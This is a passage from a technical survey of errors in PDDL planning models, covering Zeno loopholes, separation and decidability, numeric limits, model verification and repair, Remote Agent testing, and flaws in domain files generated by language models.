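  :duration (<= ?duration 6)
  :condition (at start (idle ?r))
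  :effect (and (at start (not (idle ?r)))
               (at end (idle ?r))
               (at end (increase (energy ?r) 1))))
```

The fact "idle" works as a lock against overlapping charges, so successive starts and ends interfere. If they must lie at least 0.001 minutes apart, the fastest plan begins like this:

```
 0:      (charge rover)  [0.001]
 0.002:  (charge rover)  [0.001]
 0.004:  (charge rover)  [0.001]
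```

After ten charges, the rover has its 10 units in 0.019 minutes, or about one second, and it finishes digging at minute 20.02. The result depends on the minimum separation:

| Minimum separation (minutes) | Charges in one minute | Shortest plan for digging (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50 | 20.2 |
| 0.001 | 500 | 20.02 |
| 0.0005 | 1,000 | 20.01 |
| any positive gap | no limit | none |

Halving the separation doubles the energy the rover can gain in a minute, even though the battery and charger are the same in every row. The gain therefore comes from a technical tolerance, not from the battery or charger. Changing the time unit has a similar effect. If the modeler writes the durations in hours but keeps the number 0.001, the separation becomes 3.6 seconds, and the rover gains at most 500 units an hour instead of 500 a minute.

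A PDDL2.1 plan is finite, so it never contains infinitely many charges. But if the model allows any positive gap between charges, a plan can fit any number of them into a minute, and there is no fastest plan because the planner can always shorten the gaps.

Vašíček and colleagues describe a related problem with a bank that charges a fee as soon as a balance falls below 1,000. They use the event calculus, a logic for reasoning about events and change, in which a withdrawal affects the balance only after the moment it happens. There is no first moment after the withdrawal, so their program keeps looking for an earlier time forever. They call this behavior "Zeno-like" because the customer pays only one fee. One repair delays the fee by a millionth of a time unit, and another charges it at the moment of the withdrawal.

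The author of the charging action has three obvious repairs, which fix different things. The table assumes a separation of 0.001 minutes.

| Model | Time to gain 10 units (minutes) | Most energy after one minute | Most energy with unlimited time |
|---|---|---|---|
| no repair | 0.019 | 500 | unlimited |
| each charge takes at least 6 minutes | 60.009 | 0 | unlimited |
| gain proportional to duration | 60.009 | 0.167 | unlimited |
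| capacity of 100 units | 0.019 | 100 | 100 |

A minimum duration works only if it matches the real charging time. With a minimum of 0.1 minutes, the rover still gains 9 units in the first minute. Making the gain proportional to the duration is more reliable, because splitting one charge into many short ones then gains nothing. Fox and Long do this in a revised action for heating water, which raises the temperature by the duration times a heating rate. A cook can stop at 90 degrees, add an egg and heat the water again, and the two heatings together take as long as one uninterrupted heating.

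A capacity limit prevents the rover from storing unlimited energy but doesn't correct the charging speed. The rover can still fill the 100-unit battery in 12 seconds, use the energy and fill it again. The model needs this limit if the real battery has one, but it should also include one of the other repairs.

### How separation affects the difficulty of planning

Fox and Long's formal definitions require only *non-zero separation*, which means that interfering events happen at different times. They introduce a fixed minimum later, for checking plans with limited numerical precision. Under *ε-separation*, two interfering events at times *t* and *u* must satisfy

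|*t* − *u*| ≥ ε.

Gigante, Micheli and colleagues (2020), in *Decidability and Complexity of Action-Based Temporal Planning over Dense Time*, examine how hard it is to determine whether a temporal task has a plan. "Dense" means that there is always another time between any two times. Their models have no numeric variables, and every action has a positive minimum duration. The answer depends on the separation rule and on whether an action may overlap another copy of itself:

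| Self-overlap | ε-separation | Non-zero separation |
|---|---|---|
| forbidden | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| allowed | EXPSPACE-complete | undecidable |

PSPACE-complete problems are as hard as classical planning. EXPSPACE-complete problems are among the hardest that a program can solve with memory that grows exponentially with input size. No program can correctly solve every case of an undecidable problem.

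Temporal planning without self-overlap includes classical planning, so it is at least as hard. To show that it is no harder, Gigante and colleagues translate each task into a timed automaton, a machine with finitely many states and a set of clocks. One clock per fact records whether the fact is true, and a few clocks per action record whether it is running and how long ago it last started and ended. To separate interfering events, the automaton checks that their clocks read more than zero, or at least ε. Because no action overlaps with itself, each action needs only one set of clocks, which keeps the automaton small enough for a known method to search it with polynomial memory.

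When actions can overlap with themselves, each running copy needs its own clocks, and non-zero separation does not limit the number of copies. Gigante and colleagues prove that this makes the problem undecidable, using a puzzle of covering a rectangular grid with square tiles. Neighboring tiles must match, the first and last tiles are fixed, and the grid may have any width. No program can always determine whether such a puzzle has a solution, because the puzzle can encode any program's computation.

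In the proof, each kind of tile becomes an action that takes exactly one time unit. The planner lays the first row by starting its actions one after another before the first one ends. From then on, the preconditions require the end of an action in the old row to alternate with the start of one in the next, so every row has as many tiles as the first. Other facts record the tiles to the left and above, and the preconditions require the new tile to match both. The planning task has a plan exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

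These actions are not short, so a minimum duration would not make the problem decidable. The proof relies on an unlimited number of starts within one time unit, which ε-separation prevents. With ε = 0.001, a grid with several rows can have at most 500 columns, for the same reason that only 500 charges fit into a minute.

More generally, if *D* is the longest duration in the task, about *D*/ε copies of an action can run at once. Gigante and colleagues replace each action with that many separately named copies and forbid each copy from overlapping itself. Because *D* and ε are written compactly as numbers in the input, the new task can be exponentially larger, and solving it can take exponential memory. They use the tiling puzzle with a maximum width to prove that the problem is this hard.

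Forbidding self-overlap doesn't prevent the 500 charges in a minute, because those follow one another.

### Events that happen automatically

In PDDL2.1, only planned actions cause changes. *Modelling Mixed Discrete-Continuous Domains for Planning* (Fox and Long, 2006) presents PDDL+, a language in which the world also changes on its own. A *process* changes numbers continuously while its condition holds, and an *event* happens at the instant its condition becomes true. A plan still lists only the actions, so a validator must work out which processes and events those actions set off.

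In an *event cascade*, one event triggers another at the same instant, and that event can trigger a third. Suppose the rover model has an event that adds 1 unit of charge whenever the rover is plugged in and has less than 10 units. When the planner plugs in an empty rover, ten events fill the battery before any time passes. The separation rule doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't delay events. The correct model uses a process that adds 1/6 of a unit per minute and an event that stops the process at 10 units.

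Some cascades of events never end, as in Vašíček and colleagues' example of a light that turns off as soon as it is on and turns on as soon as it is off. The model then doesn't determine whether the light is on. In PDDL+, neither time nor the plan can continue while an event is pending, so switching on such a light makes every later action impossible.

A cascade can even carry out an arbitrary computation. Fox and Long show how to turn each instruction of a simple computer program into an event, with one action to start the program and "halted" as the goal. The plan that consists of this single action is valid exactly when the program halts, so no validator can judge every PDDL+ plan correctly. The problem doesn't arise in PDDL2.1, where the plan lists every action that causes a change. (Fox and Long require every event to have a numeric condition, which the events in their proof lack, but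 adding a comparison that is always true would satisfy the rule.)

One proposal for practical validation is to forbid cascades and allow only polynomials and some exponential functions for continuous change. It is also limited to models in which the order of simultaneous events doesn't affect the result. A modeler can check this by comparing events in pairs.

Forbidding cascades doesn't prevent all Zeno behavior. A bouncing ball never hits the floor twice at the same instant, but its bounces can get closer together without limit. If each bounce halves the ball's speed, each flight takes half as long as the previous one. If the first flight takes 1 second, infinitely many flights finish within 2 seconds.

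Fox and Long define a valid execution as a finite sequence of actions, events and periods of time. No finite sequence can include all the bounces, so nothing in the model can happen after 2 seconds. If the model also contains a robot that needs 3 seconds to open a door, the robot has no valid plan once the ball is bouncing, even if it never touches the ball.

Vašíček and colleagues warn that the obvious repair, a minimum time between bounces, makes the ball fall through the floor. They suggest instead stopping the ball once a bounce is shorter than some limit, or subtracting a fixed amount of speed at each bounce.

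Zeno behavior can also hide a failure, as in a standard example with two leaking water tanks. Each tank loses 20 units of water per time unit, and a pipe supplies 30 units per time unit to one tank at a time. When a tank's level falls to 50, the pipe immediately switches to that tank. If both tanks start at 100, the pipe switches at times 2.5, 6.25, 8.125, 9.0625 and so on, approaching 10.

Together the two tanks lose 10 more units per time unit than they receive, but neither falls below 50 before time 10. At time 10 both levels would be exactly 50, and at least one would then have to fall below 50. A program that moves from one switch to the next never reaches time 10, so it never finds a level that is too low. If the pipe has to stay at each tank for at least one time unit, the problem shows up, because one tank is down to 48.75 at time 9.125.

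Vašíček and colleagues added a check to their program that stops the endless search in the bank example. The check looks for one event recurring at ever earlier times, with no definite delay between occurrences. It can't detect the Zeno behavior of the tanks, where each delay has a definite length but is shorter than the previous one.

Fox and Long also describe restricted versions of PDDL+ for which a program can always determine whether a plan exists. In these versions, an event can only lead to an error state from which nothing else happens, which rules out cascades and repeated bounces. The restrictions exclude many useful models, including Fox and Long's example of a solar-powered planetary lander.

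### Levels outside their limits

Numeric loopholes can occur without very short actions or automatic events. PDDL sets no minimum for a number, so a fuel level becomes negative if an action subtracts more fuel than the tank contains. In a numeric version of Fox and Long's vehicle example, a car uses 40 units of fuel from Paris to Berlin and 30 from Berlin to Rome. Their drive action requires enough fuel for the road ahead. Without this requirement, a car that starts with 50 units arrives in Rome with −20. The earlier version with the levels full, half and empty avoids this, because no level comes after "empty".

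A check before the action can still let the level fall below zero if it ignores how much the action will use. Suppose the drive action requires only that the fuel level be above 0. The car leaves Paris with 50 units and Berlin with 10, so it passes both checks but arrives in Rome with −20.

Fox and Long's "recharge" action has the same problem at the upper limit. It requires the rover's energy to be at most its capacity at the start but doesn't account for the energy the recharge will add. A rover with a full battery of 100 units can therefore recharge again, and if each recharge adds 50 units, it finishes with 150.

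Simultaneous increases can exceed a limit even when each action allows for its own gain. Suppose a rover's battery holds 90 of 100 units, and the rover can charge from a solar panel and a cable at the same time. Each charging action adds 10 units and requires at the start that the battery has room for them. Both conditions hold, and both actions end at the same instant, leaving 110 units. PDDL2.1 permits the simultaneous additions because their order doesn't affect the result.

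Moving the capacity check to the end of the charging action fixes the problem. Each action's check then depends on the energy level that the other action changes as it ends, so the two endings interfere and can't coincide. Whichever action ends second fails its check because the battery is already full. Reserving the capacity when charging starts would also work.

If a level changes continuously, checking it only at the start and end of each action can miss a violation in between. In the lander example, the battery starts at 45% and falls to about 20% almost three hours after dawn, when solar power has just risen enough to meet demand. No action starts or ends at that moment, so a validator has to check the whole curve to ensure that the charge never falls below the safety limit.

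Validators also need some numerical tolerance. Fox and Long mention a task in which an action must happen at time √2, which has no finite decimal form, so a validator needs a tolerance of about 0.01 to accept 1.41. In ordinary computer arithmetic, adding 0.1 ten times typically gives slightly less than 1, so an exact check could reject a correct plan.

This tolerance can matter if the quantities in the model are very small. Suppose taking a photo uses 0.004 units of energy, and the validator ignores shortfalls of up to 0.01. A rover with an empty battery can take two photos before the check fails, because the third would leave it 0.012 units short. With smaller units, in which a photo uses 4, the same tolerance wouldn't allow even one photo. Rounding is worse because its errors can accumulate. If a program rounds each energy cost to two decimal places, 0.004 becomes 0, and the rover can take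 any number of photos without using energy.

The validation method that Fox and Long describe uses the same ε as the numerical tolerance and the minimum separation between interfering events. Increasing it to slow down the charging rover would therefore also loosen the checks on energy levels. They suggest letting modelers choose ε for each domain, but a single value may not suit both purposes.

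## Telling from a plan that the model is wrong

Even a validator with perfect arithmetic would accept almost all the unintended plans in the preceding sections. The validator VAL reads the domain file, the problem file and the plan, then steps through the plan from the initial state. At each step it checks the action's preconditions and applies its effects, and at the end it checks the goal. If the "unload" action is missing the precondition that the truck must be in the town where it unloads, VAL doesn't check the truck's location, and it accepts a plan in which a truck in A unloads a parcel in C. The planner built the plan from the same domain and problem files, so passing VAL is evidence that the planner followed the model, but not that the model is correct.

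Evidence about the model has to come from a source that doesn't share its errors.

| Source | What it can reveal | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| A person who knows the job | a step that nobody could or should carry out | long plans are tiring to read, and an action's name can hide what its definition lacks |
| A simulator | a physically impossible step, even if the model has no predicate for the obstacle | the simulator is also a model, and it has no information about what the user wants |
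| Execution | what really happens | the harm may already have happened, and a harmful plan can run exactly as modeled |
| A second model | steps that are legal in only one of the two models | both authors may have overlooked the same thing |

A second model is useful only if someone writes it from the requirements, because a model that starts as a copy of the domain file will contain the same errors.

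### Reading a suspicious plan

A reviewer with a doubtful plan can go through five checks:

1. Compare the plan's cost with a lower bound worked out by hand.
2. Look for actions that any real plan would need but this one lacks.
3. Replay the plan, write down each state, and test it against the invariants.
4. Ask someone who knows the job for the first step they would reject.
5. Find the line that is missing from the model and would have made that step illegal.

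Suppose an optimal planner returns this plan for the parcel swap: load p2 at A, drive to B, drive to C, unload p2, load p1, and unload p1 at A. The plan has 6 actions, but counting by hand gives a minimum of 8 (two loads, two unloads, and four drives), so either the model or the bound is wrong. The reviewer has to derive the bound from the map and the job, because a planner running on the flawed file would also give 6. A plan that meets the bound can still be wrong. If the real truck holds only one parcel, the 8-action plan that loads p1 before unloading p2 meets the bound but can't be carried out.

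The plan omits the drives from C back to A. Parcel p1 starts in C and has to travel to A in the truck, so the reviewer should check how it gets there.

Two errors each allow this plan, and they can be told apart by replaying it. The middle column of the table gives the truck's locations under a model in which "drive" doesn't delete the truck's old location, and the right-hand column gives them under a model in which "unload" doesn't check where the truck is.

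| Step | Action | Truck, faulty "drive" | Truck, faulty "unload" |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | | A | A |
| 1 | load p2 at A | A | A |
| 2 | drive A to B | A, B | B |
| 3 | drive B to C | A, B, C | C |
| 4 | unload p2 at C | A, B, C | C |
| 5 | load p1 at C | A, B, C | C |
| 6 | unload p1 at A | A, B, C | C |

A driver would reject step 6 in both cases, since the real truck is in C. The faulty "drive" already violates the invariant that the truck is in exactly one town at step 2, but checking invariants doesn't expose the faulty "unload", because every state in that plan is possible.

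To find the missing line, the reviewer asks what should have prevented step 6. That step should require the truck to be in A. If the replayed state lists the truck in A, the reviewer works backward to the action that should have deleted that fact, which is the drive in step 2. If it doesn't, "unload" must be missing the precondition. The same search can also find an extra line, such as an add effect or initial fact that wrongly put the truck in A.

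### Making the forbidden state the goal

Reading a plan helps only when the plan already looks suspicious. The model's author can also check for errors directly by giving the planner a forbidden state as its goal. If the planner finds a plan, that plan shows how the model allows the state to be reached. If a complete planner proves that no plan exists, the state is unreachable from the given initial state.

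Pozanco and colleagues illustrate this with an approval workflow for client applications. Submitting an application completes it if all the documents are in. Staff can approve any complete application directly, and they can escalate an application if there are concerns about the client. No application should be both approved and escalated. When all the documents are in and there are concerns about the client, a planner reaches this forbidden combination in three steps: submit, escalate, approve.

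One possible repair is to allow direct approval only for safe clients. Another is to remove the fact "escalated" from the effects of the escalation action. That also makes the forbidden state unreachable, but only because escalating an application no longer marks it as escalated. Choosing between them requires knowing how the office works.

Pozanco and colleagues' programs look for a small set of edits that leaves no plan to the forbidden state. They use only edits that can't make new plans legal, which the monotonicity result identifies, and they compare three approaches:

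- ALLMIN lists the plans that reach the forbidden state without repeating a state. It then solves an optimization problem to find the fewest edits that block them all. Since there can be a huge number of plans, the researchers capped the list at 10,000 and also tried caps of 100 and 10.
- The search methods make one edit at a time and run a planner after each. If the planner still reaches the forbidden state, they consider only edits that would break the plan it found. Breadth-first search tries all single edits before any pairs, so its first solution has the fewest edits. Depth-first search keeps adding edits up to a fixed number before it backtracks. Monte Carlo tree search favors edits that make the remaining plans longer.
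- AGA (action goal achievers) doesn't search. It picks the forbidden fact that the fewest actions add, and removes that add effect from all of them.

They ran these methods on 90 tasks with a limit of 30 minutes each. Forty were synthetic and had 8 to 64 plans that led to the forbidden state. The other fifty were the ten smallest tasks from each of five standard planning domains, with the ordinary goal treated as forbidden.

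| Method | Synthetic tasks solved, of 40 | Standard tasks solved, of 50 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGA | 40 | 50 | 90 |
| ALLMIN, 100 plans | 40 | 9 | 49 |
| Depth-first, up to 15 edits | 20 | 23 | 43 |
| Breadth-first | 10 | 32 | 42 |
| ALLMIN, 10,000 plans | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 12 | 21 | 33 |
| ALLMIN, 10 plans | 10 | 14 | 24 |

With only 10 plans, ALLMIN often blocked those 10 but left others open, and with 10,000 it ran out of time or memory on most of the standard tasks.

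AGA's perfect score is weak evidence that the method works well. A fact that is false at the start stays false if no action adds it, so AGA can fail only by running out of time or memory. It also used 47.8% more edits than necessary on the synthetic tasks. More importantly, a task counted as solved once the forbidden state was unreachable, and the experiment didn't test whether a planner could still solve ordinary tasks with the edited model.

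In the delivery model, suppose "drive" doesn't delete the truck's old location, and the author forbids the truck from being in A and C at once. A single edit can enforce this by removing the effect that puts the truck in C when it drives there from B. But the truck can then never reach C, so the parcel swap has no plan. The correct repair takes four edits, one for each drive along a road, because these programs edit every grounded action separately. A program that minimizes the number of edits will therefore choose the useless repair over the correct one. Editing whole action definitions, which Pozanco and colleagues name as future work, would reduce the correct repair to one edit.

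Some of the repairs the researchers inspected were stranger. In Blocks World, a program disabled actions by adding the precondition on(d,d), which requires block d to be on top of itself. No state in that domain satisfies this, so an action with that precondition can never appear in a plan. In a satellite domain, Monte Carlo tree search produced a repair that required an instrument to be calibrated before the satellite could calibrate it. No other action could calibrate the instrument, so it stayed uncalibrated. Both repairs meet the researchers' goal of making the task unsolvable with few edits. The researchers suggest restricting the allowed edits to exclude such cases. A modeler could also require that a set of known good plans stay legal, which would rule out the repair that keeps the truck out of C.

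### Counterexamples that no planner would return

A search for a forbidden state can also raise false alarms, because it ignores whether a planner with a real goal would ever return the bad sequence. Anas Shrinah and Kerstin Eder, in *Goal-constrained Planning Domain Model Verification of Safety Properties*, demonstrate this with a cave-diving domain from a 2014 competition. A diver uses one oxygen tank for each swim and each photo, and must never be away from the entrance without a full tank within reach. The mission is to photograph a place inside the cave and return to the surface. They searched for a drowning diver under four sets of conditions:

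| The sequence must include | Result |
|---|---|
| a drowning | the diver takes one tank, swims in and has no air left |
| a drowning and the photo | the diver takes two tanks, swims in, takes the photo and has no air left |
| a drowning, the photo and a return to the surface | the diver completes the mission, dives again and drowns |
| the same, with no actions allowed after the mission is complete | no such sequence |

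The last search shows that the model is safe for this mission. Shrinah and Eder therefore treat the other three results as false alarms.

They dismiss the second plan because the real goal includes returning to the surface. But a planner would produce exactly this plan if the problem's author forgot that half of the goal, which shows how much the diver's safety depends on one line in the problem file.

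Shrinah and Eder's definition of a valid counterexample excludes any plan that would still reach the goal with some of its actions removed. The guarantee therefore applies only to planners that never return plans with unnecessary actions, and many satisficing planners do return such plans. It also covers only one initial state and one goal at a time, although Shrinah and Eder expect that their method could check every goal in applications with relatively few goals.

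By this standard, the approval workflow has no flaw, because a planner whose goal is approval would submit the application and approve it without needing to escalate it in between. But if the model describes what different employees may do, the flaw is real, because one employee can escalate an application that another then approves. Adding the real goal to the search makes sense when a planner will choose all the actions, but searching for the forbidden state alone is the better test when people or other programs choose some of them.

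### Repair from plans that should fail

Once a reviewer knows which step of a plan should fail, a program can look for the line missing from the model. Lin and colleagues' program takes a flawed domain model, plans that should work, and plans that should fail, each with its failing step marked. It looks for the smallest set of edits to the model that makes every good plan legal and every bad plan fail at its marked step.

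For a marked step, the program checks each fact in turn. If the step requires the fact and the fact is true, the program can remove the add effect that last made it true, or add a delete effect to an action between that point and the marked step. If the fact isn't a precondition of the step, the program can add it as one. This is similar to the last check in the reading procedure. When step 6 of the suspicious delivery plan is marked, adding the missing line is the only single edit that works for each of the two faulty models. Adding a delete effect to "load", for instance, would take the truck out of A before it could leave, so the plan would fail too early, at step 2.

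The program does less well when there are more errors. Lin and colleagues randomly damaged 15 benchmark domains with both permissive and restrictive errors, and ran the program five times on each. They compared it with an earlier program that uses only good plans, by Lin, Grastien and Bercher, in *Towards Automated Modeling Assistance*. Precision is the share of proposed edits that correct a real error, and recall is the share of errors corrected. Averaging their results over the 15 domains gives:

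| Input | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| good plans only | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| good and bad plans | 0.67 | 0.44 |

Bad plans raised recall in 14 domains and left it unchanged in one. Their effect on precision is less clear. Lin and colleagues write that precision was higher with their approach in more than half of the domains, but in their published figures it was higher in 5, equal in 3 and lower in 7. They attribute the lower values to chance, because there are often several equally small repairs and the program may return any of them.

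Even when given bad plans, the program corrected fewer than half of the errors on average. In a domain about a tidying robot, all of its proposed edits were right, but they corrected only 17% of the errors. This is probably because the program has no basis for changing a line when none of the supplied plans reveals an error in it.

The results were much better for the domains that the researchers damaged by hand. Besides the two described earlier, in which good plans alone led to no repairs, these included a second Blocks World model in which "unstack" didn't require an empty hand and "stack" didn't make the hand empty again. With bad plans, the program corrected both errors and made no wrong edits. The earlier program could make some repairs because the missing add effect made some good plans illegal, and it reached a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 0.30.

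The program repaired almost all the randomly damaged domains within 100 seconds, and many within 10. Finding the smallest repair is NP-complete even when the model is grounded and the input includes only bad plans, so larger inputs could take far longer. The program also can't change an action's parameters, so it can't make repairs that need a new parameter.

In the experiment, the researchers knew the correct domain, so they could have a planner generate plans that were legal in one version of the domain and illegal in the other. A modeler has no correct version to compare with. Someone or something also has to identify the step that fails. In robotics, a motion planner can do this when it finds no way for the arm to carry out an action.

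### Errors in published and deployed models

*Using Planning Domain Features to Facilitate Knowledge Engineering* (Wickler, 2011) applies automatic checks to seven domains, six of them from planning competitions. The checks use only the action definitions and don't require a plan. One infers types, another looks for actions that add and delete the same fact, and a third looks for pairs of actions whose effects cancel.

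The checks found few problems in the seven domains. The inferred types matched what the domain authors seemed to intend, and no action was defined to add and delete the same fact. The only surprise was in Logistics, where the actions for loading trucks and airplanes have the same effects, as do the two for unloading. Wickler suggests that an author could merge each pair, but the duplication doesn't cause absurd plans. Seven domains are a small sample, and competition domains have had many users who could have reported errors.

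In the delivery model, the third check would test that driving from B to A undoes driving from A to B, as it should, and that unloading undoes loading. If driving, loading or unloading lacks its delete effect, the effects no longer cancel, so the check would reveal the omission even without a bad plan. It wouldn't reveal a missing precondition, because it compares only effects.

The planner on NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft went through much more extensive tests. It was part of a program called the Remote Agent. *Planning at 96 Million Kilometers from Earth* (Muscettola, 2000) reports that the Remote Agent controlled the spacecraft over a period of four days, in an experiment that began on May 17, 1999. The planner also relied on a hand-written domain model, though it was not a classical planner, since it arranged activities with start and end times on parallel timelines. Nobody could review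 a plan before the spacecraft carried it out.

*Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner* (Smith, Feather and Muscettola, 2000) describes checking plans against a description of the requirements separate from the domain model. Spacecraft engineers reviewed the requirements in English. The testers then restated them in formal logic, and a program checked each plan against them. According to an item in Tech Briefs, users of the checking program write a database query by hand to express the intent of each constraint. An omission from the domain model would therefore not carry over to the check, unless the requirement itself was incomplete.

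The testers varied 20 inputs, such as the start time, the state of the camera and the time the spacecraft needs to turn. Most of the 289 test cases came from two generated sets. The first, with 126 cases, covered every possible pair of the chosen values. The second, with 119 cases, changed a single value from a baseline known to give a valid plan, so when a case failed, the testers could trace the failure to the changed value.

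| Type of bug | Found by the two generated sets | Found by other means |
|---|---|---|
| no plan within the time limit | 32 | 1 |
| incorrect plan | 42 | 9 |
| interface | 28 | 24 |
| planning engine | 27 | 30 |
| total | 129 | 64 |

The cases with a single change found 104 of the 129 bugs, and those with a pair of changes found the other 25. Nearly half of those 25 kept the planner from returning a plan in time. Smith and colleagues counted bugs in the engine and interfaces separately, so most of the 51 bugs that led to incorrect plans were probably errors in the domain model.

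Even with automation, running and analyzing the 289 cases took six work-weeks. Much of that time went into interpreting failures and updating the tests whenever the domain model changed. To keep the number of cases manageable, the testers stayed close to the goals they expected to use in flight, so they had little confidence about other goals. The flight plan shrank at the last minute from six days to two, with five fewer goals, but this exposed no new bugs.

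Although the planner showed no faults during the flight, Smith and colleagues write that they had no objective measure of its reliability and that the tests probably left gaps. They had found one bug by luck while integrating the system. It appeared only for a particular combination of the engine's startup time, the time until the next navigation images, and the time needed to turn toward the first asteroid. For inputs with many possible values, the testers had relied on a test engineer's intuition to pick likely boundary points, and had used high, middle and low values where the engineer had no strong intuition. Tests chosen this way could easily have missed that combination.

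## Errors in models written by language models

People wrote the domain models discussed so far, but a *language model*, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text, can also write PDDL from a plain English description. A classical planner can then solve the resulting task. The planner's guarantees still hold, but only for the generated files.

Suppose a user writes "the truck can unload any parcel it is carrying", and the language model turns this into an "unload" action that requires the parcel to be in the truck but doesn't require the truck to be in the town where the parcel is unloaded. An optimal planner then returns a plan that unloads a parcel in a town where the truck isn't. The planner has worked correctly, and the error is in the translation. The user left out where the truck has to be because a human reader would take it for granted, so the language model had to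 add that condition itself.

In some studies, the language model writes a whole domain file, so any part of an action can be wrong. In others, it is given a correct domain file and writes only a problem file, which limits the errors to objects, initial facts, goals and metrics.

### What the generated files get wrong

The most common serious error seems to be omission. *Text2World* (Hu, Chen et al., 2025) tested 16 language models on 101 domains. The descriptions given to the language models listed the predicates and explained roughly what each action does, but deliberately left out the preconditions and effects. The researchers compared the results with reference files using the F1 score, which falls when a language model omits an item or adds a surplus one. The best language model, DeepSeek-R1, scored below 60% on preconditions and on effects. When the researchers examined the errors by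 hand, they found that most were omitted preconditions or effects. Missing preconditions are permissive errors, and missing delete effects usually are too.

Wrong types are also common, but a checking program can catch many of them. Huang, Wu and colleagues (*SPAR*, 2025) had language models write 30 domain files for drones. When the prompts were simple, their checker found 41 errors in GPT-4.1-mini's files, including 14 wrong object types and 13 predicates used inconsistently with their definitions. It found 62 errors in DeepSeek-Chat's files. Better examples and step-by-step instructions reduced the totals to 23 for GPT-4.1-mini and 15 for DeepSeek-Chat. In an older experiment with a version of GPT-4, Smirnov, Joublin and colleagues (*Generating consistent PDDL domains with Large Language Models*, 2024) found that 37% of the detected inconsistencies were wrong types and 26% were parameters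 that the action didn't declare.

Language models can also leave out whole actions. *UniDomain* (2025) describes a system that builds domain files from demonstrations of real-world tasks. Among the system's failed files, 48% had syntax errors, 39% lacked a necessary action and 35% had an action with contradictory preconditions and effects. Some files had more than one of these problems.

In problem files, the typical error is an incomplete initial state. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, report that language models had trouble stating where balls are and which grippers are free in the Gripper domain. On tasks with time or numbers, the models also omitted metrics or gave the wrong ones.

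Automatic checks can find few of these errors, as an earlier experiment shows. In *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models*, GPT-4 wrote 41 actions in 2023, and graduate students who knew PDDL marked 59 errors in them. A household domain had 53 of the errors, a tire-changing domain had 4 and Logistics had 2. Only three were syntax errors, which a validator can report. The other 56 were factual, such as an action that picks up an object without checking whether something is stacked on top of it. GPT-4 corrected all 56 after 59 messages in plain English. It needed the extra messages because it introduced two new errors and one correction had to be repeated. GPT-3.5-Turbo made more than 350 errors in its own versions of the actions. When given GPT-4's errors to correct, it couldn't fix them all and sometimes introduced new ones.

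### Four tests of a generated model

Researchers who have a correct domain model for comparison can run four tests. The table shows these tests applied to two faulty versions of the delivery model. In one, the "unload" action doesn't check the truck's location, which is a permissive error. In the other, it doesn't add the parcel's new location, which is a restrictive error.

| Test | Truck's location not checked | Parcel's new location not added |
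|---|---|---|
| The files parse | passes | passes |
| The task has a plan | passes, with 6 actions | fails |
| A plan from the true model runs in the generated one | passes | fails |
| A plan from the generated model runs in the true one | fails | no plan to run |

Only the last test detects the permissive error. The second and third tests can't detect it because the correct 8-action plan is still legal in the faulty model.

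Oswald, Obolensky and colleagues (2026), in *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation*, combine the last two tests in one score:

score = ½(*f* + *b*),

where *f* is the share of plans from the true model that are legal in the generated one, and *b* is the share of plans from the generated model that are legal in the true one. If the generated model has no plans, *b* is 0. Testing the shortest plans for the faulty "unload" gives *f* = 1 and *b* = 0, so a model whose shortest plans all fail in the world still scores 50%.

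The last test can miss dormant errors, such as a "load" action that doesn't delete the parcel's old location. Oswald and colleagues reduce this problem by generating up to 100 plans per task. A longer plan might expose the error by loading the same parcel twice in a row, which the true model forbids.

Huang and colleagues also test plans from the generated models in the true model, and vice versa. Their best method generated models in which a planner solved 95% of 270 problems, but they warn that a solution in a generated model may not work in the true one. Plans from the true model ran in the generated models more often than the reverse. I would expect the opposite if the generated models had only restrictive errors, so this suggests that the errors lean permissive. It doesn't show that permissive errors were more numerous, because a planner looking for short plans tends to use any shortcut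 an error creates.

Other studies do not run the last test. *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in off-the-shelf LLMs* (2025) checks whether problem files parse, have a plan and are equivalent to a reference. It finds that most of the 20 language models can write files that parse, but performance drops sharply on the other two checks. Rosa and colleagues compare problem files with references and leave the exchange of plans to future work. Hu and colleagues compare individual preconditions and effects. This can expose a permissive error without a planner, but it can also penalize a harmless difference in wording.

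Someone who asks a language model for a new domain usually has no true model of it, so they cannot run the last test, which requires one. A validator can only confirm that a plan follows the generated files.

### Feedback loops

Many systems try to correct the first draft automatically. A program checks the files and sends its messages back to the language model, which writes a new version. The loop ends when the checks pass or the system reaches a limit on attempts. The errors this loop can remove depend on what triggers a message. The last column shows the response to the "unload" action that doesn't check the truck's location.

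| Source of feedback | What triggers a message | Response to the faulty "unload" |
|---|---|---|
| Parser and type checker | a malformed line or a wrong type | none |
| Planner | the task has no plan | none |
| Validator with plans from the true model | a correct plan fails | none |
| List of required actions | a returned plan lacks an action that every correct plan needs | the drive from B to A is missing |
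| Another language model | the file seems not to match the description | uncertain |

Parser feedback is effective at helping language models produce valid files. Hu and colleagues report that three rounds of correction raised the share of valid files from GPT-4o-mini from 48.5% to 72.3%. However, a valid file can still lack needed preconditions.

Oswald and colleagues tested validator messages and required actions on eight domains, with 20 trials for each domain and method. The required actions are *landmarks*, sets of actions of which every correct plan must contain at least one. These are the average scores when the language model received one message at a time:

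| Language model | No feedback | Correct plans that fail | Missing required actions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 54% | 64% | 71% | 67% |
| gpt-5-nano | 46% | 58% | 61% | 61% |
| deepseek-chat | 44% | 47% | 48% | 45% |

Required actions helped slightly more on average for all three language models. This would make sense if many remaining errors were permissive, but the results varied considerably between domains. Perfect scores were uncommon even with feedback. For gpt-5-mini, they rose from 17 of 160 trials without feedback to between 27 and 35, depending on the method.

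Checking a plan for required actions doesn't catch every permissive error. If the real truck holds only one parcel, the plan that loads p1 before unloading p2 can't be carried out, but it contains the same eight actions as the correct plan.

Two studies suggest that another language model can't reliably judge the files. Hu and colleagues compared a language model's judgments of generated actions with those of human annotators and found an agreement of 0.10, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Rosa and colleagues used a language model as a critic of problem files and checked 24 of its decisions by hand, of which 13 were right. Of the 12 files it accepted, 3 didn't match the description, and 8 of the 12 it rejected did match.

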